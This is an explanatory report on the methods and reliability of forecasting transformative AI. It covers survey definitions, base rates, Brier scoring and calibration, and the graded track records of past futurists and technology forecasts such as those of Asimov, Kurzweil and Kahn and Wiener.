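# Forecasting transformative AI ten to twenty years ahead: methods and reliability

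## What is being forecast and what makes a forecast checkable

Forecasting transformative AI means estimating whether, and when, artificial intelligence will change society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters poll AI researchers, extrapolate measured trends, build probability models around the cost of computing, write dated scenarios and compete in tournaments scored on accuracy. Governments, investors and AI companies use the results, and much of the interest is in the next ten to twenty years. Transformative AI has hardly any precedent, and most forecasts of it have not yet reached their date, so there is little evidence of which methods work. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write of such judgments that "there are no established methods of making them well".

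Testing whether careful speculation about the future has been any more accurate than ordinary expert opinion requires checkable forecasts. A checkable forecast defines its target precisely enough that two people who disagreed beforehand would agree afterwards on whether it came true. It also includes a probability, so that a forecaster who was nearly certain and wrong can be scored worse than one who was guessing and wrong.

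### Capability, deployment and transformation

Holden Karnofsky, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 by its effects, as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The review defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by what a system can do, which is to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in surveys of AI researchers, is a stricter standard that requires unaided machines to be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

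These definitions vary between studies. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses HLMI to mean *human*-level machine intelligence. Its definition is less demanding than that of Grace and colleagues, requiring that machines collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines that outperformed the median translator, programmer and accountant but could not rewire an old house might meet this definition, but they would not meet the one Grace and colleagues use. Sarma and colleagues count eight definitions of advanced AI in use, including one that requires a system to automate nearly all AI research.

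Differences in wording hide a larger difference in what is being forecast. A forecast may concern technical capability, when a system that can do a given task exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. It may concern deployment, when that capability has entered widely used products and workflows. Or it may concern transformation, when the effects show up in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

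The time between stages is disputed. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. The delay could be shorter for AI, because software spreads faster than electric motors (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch) and sufficiently capable systems might help to install themselves. Sceptics reply that chatbot sign-ups are a poor measure of how deeply firms have reorganised their work around chatbots. A forecaster who gives a date for transformation is therefore making at least two forecasts, one about what machines will be able to do and one about how quickly institutions will change, and readers can't tell from the date alone which forecast mainly determines it.

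The choice of target can move a forecast date by decades. In the latest round of the AI Impacts survey series, with 1,580 respondents from December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. Asked when machines could automate every occupation, they gave 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The 56-year difference is several times longer than the ten to twenty years covered by the forecasts in this report.

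Both questions in the 2023 round, whose wording Grace and colleagues print, include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so that difference should not reflect a lag between capability and deployment. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless interpret it that way for the previous round, writing that the later date requires economic deployment. (They report that language models did the primary drafting of their review.) If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why they aren't. Two differences between the questions may contribute. The HLMI question alone includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, while the occupations question follows a series of concrete cases (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher)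 and a request to name one of the last jobs that machines will be able to take over. Some respondents may also have had adoption in mind despite the instruction. Whatever the cause, a large part of a survey date can come from how the question is asked rather than from what respondents believe about AI.

Surveys that ask about the stages separately are more informative. One such study surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters, who were chosen for their top accuracy in earlier tournaments of mostly short-range questions. The economists gave a 14% probability to a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI completes years of research in days. Even in that scenario, they expected 59.3% of working-age Americans to be in the labour force in 2030, against 61.9% now, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. That would be a noticeable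 but not revolutionary change in work. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports that growth in the fastest scenarios could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. A forecast of "transformation" therefore also needs to specify a measure, because the effects on employment and output could differ greatly.

People can also disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow from it, as staff of the AI company Anthropic and American adults did in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). Over half of the staff, compared with 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic was surveying its own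 employees, and part of the difference must come from the jobs themselves, since staff at an AI company do different work from the average American.

### Deep uncertainty and rigorous speculation

Fixing the definition removes only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. This is usually called deep uncertainty, meaning that people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. A casino faces ordinary uncertainty because everyone accepts the odds, whereas forecasters of transformative AI disagree even about which model to use.

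In this report, rigorous speculation means reasoning from stated assumptions to definite claims about the future that past data cannot settle. For example, a forecaster might assume how much computing power a human-level system needs, how fast that power gets cheaper and how much a company would spend on it, and then calculate the year such a system would arrive. A reader who finds the year absurd can identify the assumption responsible and replace it, which isn't possible with a confident remark about "the next decade or so" that states no assumptions.

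An explicit claim can still be false, and a selection of successes made afterwards is weak evidence. Sarma and colleagues credit science fiction with "predictive value" because novelists explored cyberspace and ubiquitous social media before either existed, but this leaves out the many novels whose imagined futures never came about. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, had already criticized optimists for listing a few forecasts that look prescient and pessimists for listing a few that failed badly.

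### The outside view and the inside view

Take one question: will AI, by the end of 2036, have changed society as much as the Industrial Revolution did?

The outside view estimates how likely an event is from its base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. The definition of transformative AI refers to two precedents, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two such changes in roughly 12,000 years is one per 6,000 years, or about a 0.17% chance in any given decade. A forecaster who thinks that only the industrial era resembles the present might instead count one such change in the last 270 years, which gives nearly 4% per decade, some twenty times as much. The estimates differ only because they use different comparison classes, and the historical record doesn't settle which class to use.

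The inside view works from the details of the case at hand. For AI, one such detail is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sarma and colleagues cite a doubling about every seven months from 2019 into 2025. If growth of that order lasts, systems will carry out weeks of skilled work on their own long before 2036. If they then speed up AI research itself, a transformation within the decade becomes plausible. There are also obstacles. By some estimates, language models will use up the stock of good public text at some point between 2026 and 2032, and hospitals, courts and factories change their routines slowly however capable the software is.

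A forecaster who takes the outside view can miss the feature that makes the present case different, while one who takes the inside view can string together plausible steps and forget how many of them have to hold at once. A common compromise is to start from a base rate, where one exists, and adjust it for the particulars of the case. Muehlhauser says many of his colleagues had learned from forecasting research to start this way, but many of the questions they faced had no clearly relevant base rate or concerned events that had never occurred.

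### Scoring a probability

Suppose that one forecaster, leaning on the base rate, ends up at 10% for the 2036 question, and another, more impressed by the trend, says 30%. The standard way to mark them is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

score = (p − o)²

The score for a set of questions is the average of the scores on each question, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives 50% on every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. If AI transforms society by 2036, the forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the forecast of 30% scores 0.49. If it does not, they score 0.01 and 0.09.

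| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score if the true chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The last column shows why forecasters like this rule. If the true chance is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore expect their best score when they state their real opinion, and statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The column also shows that a single outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was better. If the true chance is 20%, forecasts of 10% and 30% are equally good, yet one will score much better than the other in 2036.

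Calibration is how closely the probabilities stated across many forecasts match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance will happen. Calibration is useful but easy to achieve on its own, as in Muehlhauser's example of someone who predicts with 50% confidence that a fair coin will come up heads.

If the event happened in twenty of a hundred questions whose outcomes are now known, a forecaster who said 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). Another forecaster said 80% for twenty of the questions, of which sixteen came true, and 5% for the other eighty, of which four came true. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a score of 0.07, because they could tell likely events from unlikely ones. A single question about the arrival of transformative AI can never produce a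 record like that. Evidence of a forecaster's skill has to come from other questions, together with an argument that skill on those questions carries over.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser investigated for Open Philanthropy how far to rely on long-range forecasts, which he defined as those made ten or more years ahead. Many old predictions can now be checked because their dates have passed, so he searched for studies that had graded large collections of long-range forecasts and commissioned a new one. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of these studies.

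Vague wording often makes forecasts hard to check. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can compare with the measurements. It is harder to judge a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, or one that outplayed humans at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast had come true by 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but if the phrase meant something like AGI, it failed. Modern forecasters have the same problem with the word "AGI". Prediction platforms have to write down concrete criteria before they can settle a question, but Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the target, makes it easier to reach and so probably makes the predicted dates earlier.

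A precisely worded forecast can be checked only if suitable data are available. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The graders found two sources, which disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasts about AI will be harder to check than population forecasts for a rich country, because AI companies keep private the most informative records of how much AI research AI systems already do.

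The old forecasters also seldom stated how confident they were. Having half of one's predictions come true is a good record for someone who claimed 50% confidence in them, but a poor one for someone who claimed 90%. Words such as "possibly" and "likely" can't replace a stated probability, because different readers take the same word to mean very different probabilities.

Muehlhauser also found that most exercises offer no baseline, so a grader cannot tell whether the forecasts were hard. A forecaster can build a strong record with easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. The forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. Most exercises had no concrete plan to check the results, few had people or methods compete on the same questions, and some of those that did plan a check used a scoring rule that did not reward honest probabilities.

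Even if a study overcomes all these problems and finds that one method did better, the reason may be unclear. Unless the organisers assigned methods to forecasters at random, or had some other way to isolate causes, the method may have done better only because better forecasters chose it.

His last difficulty is comparability, which may be the most serious one for AI. The research that came closest to meeting his standards was by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to forecast politics and economics one to twenty-five years ahead, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise as a share of its budget over ten years. Tetlock chose questions with clear answer options for which forecasters could find base rates. For the arrival of transformative AI, answer options are much less clear and base rates much harder to find, so neither good nor bad results on Tetlock's questions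 would automatically transfer.

Muehlhauser's complaint is about the evidence, and long-range forecasting could work well or badly even if he is right. He made it in 2019, when the accuracy results he had for Tetlock's experts came from a 2005 book and covered only a few ten-year forecasts and no twenty-five-year ones. In 2023 he added a note that Tetlock and colleagues had since published further results.

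### Three comparisons

To call a method of forecasting reliable, one has to compare it with the outcome, with a simple rule and with other people.

A forecast can be scored once the outcome is known, provided that the wording, the data and the probabilities allow it, but the score means little until it is compared with that of a simple method. On the hundred imaginary questions above, a Brier score of 0.16 is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but no better than what repeating the base rate gets. Other simple methods include extending a straight line through past values, where a time series exists, and guessing at random, where the answer options are fixed in advance. Tetlock could calculate what a "dart-throwing chimp" would score, and Muehlhauser suspects that on some questions, such as which party will hold the majority two elections from now, nobody does better than chance.

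A forecasting method should also be compared with other people's forecasts, because it can beat the simple rule and still add nothing to what any informed person would have said. Muehlhauser suggests polling broadly educated people at the time of the original forecast. Testing whether careful speculation beats ordinary expert opinion requires that both groups gave probabilities for the same event at about the same date. If a survey of researchers gives a year for HLMI and a model-builder gives a year for transformative AI, one forecast may prove wrong without showing whose method was better, because the two forecasts concern different events.

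## How past futurists' predictions turned out

Several people have counted how many old predictions about technology came true. The hit rates they report for individual forecasters range from 3% to 100%. For the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, an admirer reports 86% and a critic 7%. Differences in skill explain part of the spread, but much of it comes from how strictly the graders read the predictions and how safe the predictions were.

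### Close to half right

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) examines predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, made outside their fiction. Karnofsky chose them because he wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for getting it right. At his request, the firm Arb Research collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and extracted every prediction it could find. Arb and its contractors graded each one as right, wrong, or unclear (ambiguous or a near miss). Karnofsky then counted the predictions with horizons of at least 30 years. Most had no date, and Arb generally gave these the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

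| Author | All predictions (right, wrong, unclear) | Technology alone | Difficult | Difficult, technology alone, dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23, 29, 14) | 73% (11, 4, 8) | 48% (10, 11, 7) | 83% (5, 1, 4) |
| Clarke | 47% (129, 148, 48) | 51% (85, 82, 29) | 58% (14, 10, 4) | 55% (6, 5, 2) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19, 41, 7) | 41% (14, 20, 6) | 6% (1, 16, 1) | 0% (0, 1, 1) |

The percentages leave out unclear predictions. Asimov had 23 right and 29 wrong, or 44% right. Counting his 14 unclear predictions as wrong lowers this to 35% (23 out of 66). His score on the strictest subset is 83%, but that is only five right out of six. If one of those five were judged wrong, the score would fall to 67%, and the usual 95% confidence interval for five out of six runs from about 36% to over 99%.

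Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be planned. He also predicted that people would read documents and books on their phone screens, and that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke thought in 1960 that factories running on cheap fusion power might be extracting metals from seawater before the end of the century. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were that something probably impossible, such as time travel, would not happen.

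The most respected professional forecast of the period had a similar hit rate. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of the institute's work and listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") through 2 ("Okay") and 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"). About 45% passed, meaning their average rating was 2 or lower, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and pervasive business use of computers, and the worst included mining with nuclear explosives and human hibernation for months or years.

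Averaging the judges' ratings gave slightly odd results. A forecast failed, with an average of 2.125, if seven judges rated it "Okay" and the eighth "Not Yet", but it passed if four said "Bingo" and four said "Not Yet". Muehlhauser grants that averaging such a scale is technically improper but doubts that it changed the overall result much.

Muehlhauser is more troubled by how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, then added 25 "less likely" possibilities at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That puts the less likely items between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the items on the main list chances above 83%. A forecaster who gave all 100 innovations a 90% chance and saw 45 of them happen would have a Brier score of about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident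 even if they meant only that most of the items had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90% each. They also called the book a framework for speculation and denied that they were predicting any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser thinks the denial applied to their broad scenarios rather than to the list.

Karnofsky treats overconfidence as a separate failing. He argues that people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right, but look foolish because they presented them as near certainties. A list of predictions that is 45% right can still be useful to planners, as long as they know it is 45% right, not 90%.

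### Professional technology forecasts

Scores for more specialised forecasts vary much more widely. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources dating from 1991 to 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions within their own expertise from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also give two more generous figures: 81% of the predictions scored at least 0.5, and 89% pointed to a line of research that was still active and promising.

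*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports that 38 to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking eleven years or more ahead did.

Different grading rules explain much of the gap between 76% and 14%. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1995 for 2015 therefore had to come true between 2009 and 2021. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020, so they counted a system that appeared in 2003 as a success, though Fye and colleagues would probably have counted it as a miss. Kott and Perconti also accepted any country's prototype if it had passed its tests, even if no army had bought it, which means they graded capability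 and ignored deployment, a distinction also used in AI forecasting.

Some of their other choices also affect the score. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "it is possible, if research goes well" became a plain statement that the technology would exist. Hedged predictions therefore count as full hits or misses, and calibration can't be checked. They left out statements too vague to judge. Their list also includes opposite predictions from different sources, such as whether aircraft would carry powerful lasers. One prediction in each pair is likely to come true whatever happens, so these pairs pull the average towards a half without measuring skill. Both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, and they concluded that long-range forecasts are good enough to guide research spending. They repeated the claim for NATO in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*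 (2025), putting accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

Kott and Perconti also describe a small study with a cleaner design. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about one time in twenty. Coin tossing may be too weak a baseline, though, because it is often easy to guess that a proposed change will not happen.

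The studies agree more closely on which subjects are predictable. In the military set, predictions about sensing, computing, communications and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculate that chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.004, or 0.035 with a stricter definition of a hit). Albright found that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts in computers and communication had come true, compared with less than half in every other field. He suggested that forecasters had a trend to follow in these technologies, which were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967.

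Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasts were more accurate for computers and for autonomous or robotic technologies, but they could not explain the difference from their data. Their finding is also weaker evidence, because only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect among the nine attributes they tested. Technology area was one of the nine, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

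AI is an information technology, so this pattern is mildly encouraging for forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. It gives less reason for confidence in forecasts of transformation, because transformation also depends on factories, laboratories and institutions.

### One record at 86% and at 7%

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, wrote that Kurzweil had made 147 predictions since the 1990s. Of these, he counted 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 127, or 86%. Diamandis cited a list on Wikipedia. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu checked that list as it stood when Diamandis wrote and found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate were correct, or 7%. Counting three borderline cases as correct raises this to 7 out of 62, or 11%.

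The two men did not count exactly the same predictions, since the list is much shorter than 147, but they differed more in how they read them. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marks this wrong because only the book-sized ones were in use and the prediction joins the four sizes with "and". Kurzweil also predicted that all students would have access to computers by 2019, which Luu marks wrong because it was true only in some places.

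A rule like this penalizes detailed predictions. If a prediction has four independent parts, each with a 70% chance of coming true, there is only a 24% chance that all four will. A sympathetic grader who gives credit for the general direction will count the same prediction as a success, even if it comes true two years late. Luu also left a few predictions unchecked, explaining that the success rate was already so low that they didn't matter. This is poor grading practice, but three or four more hits would still leave Kurzweil far below 86%.

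The effect of strictness is clearest when one grader marks the same predictions both strictly and leniently. Luu gives the software engineer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 (50%) for predictions made in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. If Luu gave credit for being broadly right, as people often do when marking futurists, he would give Yegge 7 or 8 out of 9 (78% to 89%).

The results of two volunteer gradings of Kurzweil, organised by Stuart Armstrong on the discussion site LessWrong, fall between the extremes. Both graded predictions Kurzweil published in 1999, using a five-step scale from true to false. The 2013 grading covered 172 predictions about 2009, and Karnofsky reports about as many "true" or "weakly true" verdicts as "false" or "weakly false" ones. The 2020 grading covered 105 predictions about 2019. In that grading, 52% of the verdicts were "false", and "false" and "weakly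 false" verdicts together outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" ones by almost three to one. The predictions with the longer horizon did worse, but they also made different claims, so the horizon may not be the only reason.

Vague wording makes verdicts unstable even when the grader is trying to be fair. In 1949 Heinlein predicted space travel in much less than fifty years. Arb marked him wrong, and a reader commenting on Karnofsky's post objected that Sputnik flew eight years later. The person who collected Arb's data replied that Heinlein was writing about elderly relatives retiring to the Moon, so he must have meant travel for ordinary people. Arb had also marked as correct a prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. It changed that verdict to ambiguous after the same reader complained, but the reader still thought the prediction was plainly wrong.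 Arb paid for corrections and published them, which most graders don't do.

Extracting and scoring predictions with a language model still involves human judgment. In early 2025, Jonny Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used a model to do this for a single Asimov article. Ten of the extracted predictions matched ones in Arb's set, and seven of those got the same score. The model generally scored more harshly than Arb did. Spicer had adjusted its instructions several times to bring its scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is partly a result of his adjustments.

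### Hit rates and difficulty

The best record in Luu's study belongs to Bryan Caplan, an economist who reports winning all 23 of his public bets. The bets have precise terms and are easy to settle. But Caplan mostly waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it. Luu points out that someone using this method will not predict a large change until it is already very likely. Caplan's record therefore does not show that he could predict large changes decades ahead.

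He also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and Britain left a month after that date.

To compare Caplan with Asimov, a grader needs to know how likely each prediction looked when it was made. A forecaster who gets nine of ten predictions right has done only as well as expected if informed people would have given each a 90% chance. Getting four of ten right is impressive if they would have given each a 10% chance, because they would have expected only one hit. Betting odds supply part of this information, since they show what the other side was willing to accept. Most of Caplan's bets were at even odds, but his opponents were not a sample of informed opinion, because he chose them for views he thought were unrealistic.

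Arb was the only grader of futurists that tried to measure difficulty directly. Its scorers rated each prediction from 1 (already generally known) through 3 (speculation in line with a trend) to 5 (no trend behind it). Karnofsky calls predictions rated 4 or 5 "difficult." Without those, Asimov was right on 13 of 31 decided predictions and Heinlein on 18 of 43, both 42%. Their records differ because of the difficult predictions, where Asimov was right on 10 of 21 and Heinlein on 1 of 17. The overall rates, 44% for Asimov and 32% for Heinlein, understate how much better Asimov did.

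Clarke was right on 58% of his difficult predictions but only 45% of the others, and Asimov also did slightly better on the difficult ones. We would expect the opposite if the scale measured difficulty well. The scorers had to guess, half a century later, what had once seemed obvious, and they may have been readier to call a prediction bold when they knew it had come true. The small number of predictions could also explain the result. The people involved also disagreed on individual cases. Arb lowered Clarke's 1964 prediction of instant worldwide contact by satellite from the difficult group to a 3, and Karnofsky thinks that was a mistake.

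### Whether the record is "fine"

Karnofsky commissioned the grading because a common objection to forecasts of transformative AI is that past thinkers were hopeless at predicting the distant future. He concludes that they were not. He finds Asimov impressive, Heinlein bad and Clarke somewhere in between. He calls the overall record "fine", about what one would expect from a thoughtful person trying their hand at something, but admits that there is no numerical benchmark for "fine" and that others could read the same predictions differently. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, reports Arb's similar conclusion that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

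Karnofsky then argues that today's AI forecasts should be more accurate than those of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, who predicted casually, gave no probabilities and offered little reasoning. Forecasters of transformative AI can draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took Open Philanthropy staff thousands of hours. Many of the people who wrote those reports had trained themselves in calibration. Karnofsky discloses that he was co-head of Open Philanthropy when he wrote this. He adds that even accuracy like Asimov's, or possibly Heinlein's, would justify taking seriously the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history.

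A one-in-seventeen record on difficult predictions might be reason enough to prepare for a predicted catastrophe, because the stakes are high, but it is no reason to think the forecast is accurate.

Luu disputes both steps in an appendix to his post. On the futurists' record, he argues that Karnofsky repeatedly rounds in their favour. Arb's third category combines ambiguous predictions with near misses, and Karnofsky leaves all of them out of his percentages. Luu would leave out only the ambiguous ones and count near misses as wrong. That would give Asimov a figure somewhere between 35% and 44%, depending on how many of his 14 predictions in that category were near misses. Luu concedes that the three writers would still score well above the futurists he graded himself. He also found entries marked "unambiguously right" that he would not call predictions, including a passage in which the author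 only asks whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

Luu's sharpest complaint concerns Kurzweil. In the 2020 grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 12% of the volunteers' verdicts were "true". This is often quoted as 12% of the predictions, and Luu says Karnofsky read it this way. But volunteers could skip any predictions they liked, so predictions with more verdicts count for more. Luu instead averages the verdicts on each prediction and finds that only 3 of the 105 come out as "true". He is right that the pooled verdicts can't be read as a share of predictions, but his own method is biased away from both ends of the scale, because a prediction averages out as "true" or "false" only if nearly everyone agrees. The "false" group also shrinks, from 52% of verdicts to 32 of the 105 predictions, or 30%. Misses far outnumber hits by either method, which fits Karnofsky's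 "mediocre" better than his "fine".

The dispute over today's forecasts is harder to settle. Luu thinks that the Open Philanthropy reports resemble the work of earlier futurists with probabilities added at the end. He notes that in one report the chance of transformative AI ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes, and that the person who estimated that improvement was not a hardware specialist. John Wentworth, commenting on Karnofsky's post, went further and guessed that the serious modern reports would do somewhat worse than the science fiction writers, because their authors want to look respectable as well as be right. Arb's data collector replied that the science fiction writers had a strong bias towards being entertaining.

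None of them could cite graded, modern-style forecasts spanning several decades. The closest historical case is *The Year 2000*. It had an institute and five years of work behind it, yet its 45% accuracy is about what Asimov and Clarke achieved with little apparent effort. The comparison is rough because the predictions and grading rules differed, but it doesn't support the idea that more effort makes forecasts more accurate. Kahn and Wiener lacked calibration training and the later research on forecasting, however, so Karnofsky can still argue that modern efforts are different.

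Two other commenters on the post questioned how far the record carries over to transformative AI. One suspected that writers whose visions of the future aged badly would never have become the "Big Three", so Karnofsky had selected for accuracy after all. The other thought that an AI which does science faster than people is a much wilder prediction than anything in Arb's set, and doubted that a hit rate for phones and Mars probes is much evidence about it.

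Luu has a different explanation of what makes predictions succeed. To avoid picking the futurists himself, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, and every one he could score did badly. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for the part of a 1997 book that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon got the best result, 10%, for a 1998 book. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, mostly made predictions too vague to score. In Luu's view, the futurists all had a shallow knowledge of many subjects and applied one or two big ideas, usually exponential growth, to all of them. They also seldom examined their own mistakes.

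In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. The actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it was not accelerating. Much of the worldwide gain came from reducing early deaths, which cannot continue forever. Someone who knew demography would have seen the problem at the time. Kurzweil later moved his predicted date to 2029.

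The successful predictors, by contrast, knew their subject in depth and criticised their own errors. Luu names Yegge, who worked in the software industry, and Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives of the 1990s, who foresaw in internal memos that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. The evidence for this half of his argument is much weaker. The independent list had produced no good forecasters, so Luu chose these people from memory, which he acknowledges could bias the result. The memos gave no dates, so he could not score them. Caplan, who has the best record of all, relies on judging which claims are exaggerated, and Luu did not examine his reasoning. Luu also mentions Steve Ballmer, a later head of Microsoft, who had just as much information but declared that the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share. These cases cannot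 show that deep knowledge is enough to make good long-range predictions about technology, though it may well be necessary.

### Futurists and "elite common sense"

Muehlhauser's 2014 post *Futurism's Track Record* compares futurists with "elite common sense", roughly what educated and influential people believe at a given time. He wrote that elite common sense almost always greatly underestimates what technology will make feasible, while futurists are far more accurate about feasibility, provided they respect known physics. But he thought futurists often predict dates that are too early, and that like everyone else they are poor at foreseeing social consequences and which inventions will sell. This was his impression after reading many old predictions. He said a systematic survey would be expensive, and asked whether others had formed a different view.

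None of the gradings tests whether futurists predicted better than other educated people of their time, because nobody polled educated people in 1949 or 1967 about the same predictions. Muehlhauser's evidence also has a weakness on machine intelligence, the subject that matters most here. For technologies not yet shown to be possible or impossible, he looked at which way informed opinion was moving. Few intellectuals in 1955 thought that a machine with general intelligence was feasible, and many more did by 2014. He counted this in favour of the early believers, although it shows only that they persuaded people, not that they were right.

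Arb's difficulty scale is the nearest substitute for a poll. The three writers got 25 of their 62 decided difficult predictions right, or 40%. If people relying on common sense would have dismissed all 62, they would have been right more often than the writers. Yet they could still have badly underestimated technology, as Muehlhauser says. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they gave each prediction a 10% chance and the writers gave each 90%. The common-sense forecasts would then have a Brier score of 0.33 and the writers' forecasts 0.49, where lower is better. Both are worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time, because the common-sense forecasts were too dismissive and the writers were too sure. Which group scores better depends on whether Heinlein is included. Without him, the writers got 24 of 45 right, or 53%, and they score 0.38 against 0.44 for common sense.

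The evidence for Muehlhauser's claim about dates is mixed. Kurzweil's predictions fit it well, and so do Asimov's, according to a *Scientific American* review of his 1964 predictions, which concludes that almost every new technology arrives later than science fiction writers imagine. But Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time to an event as often as they underestimated it. Both results can be true, because Muehlhauser was describing futurists, while Fye and colleagues graded a broad collection of technology forecasts, including many from government documents. Counting early and late arrivals may also miss some of the most premature predictions, because an event that still hasn't happened has no date to compare with the forecast.

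Fye and colleagues also found that expert forecasts included the largest number of events that eventually happened, while quantitative forecasts were the most accurate overall, when accuracy also required the right date. They conclude that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and that quantitative methods are better for predicting when. This is close to Muehlhauser's picture of people who see what is possible but misjudge the timing. It also suggests that quantitative methods could improve the timing, at least where there are data to extrapolate.

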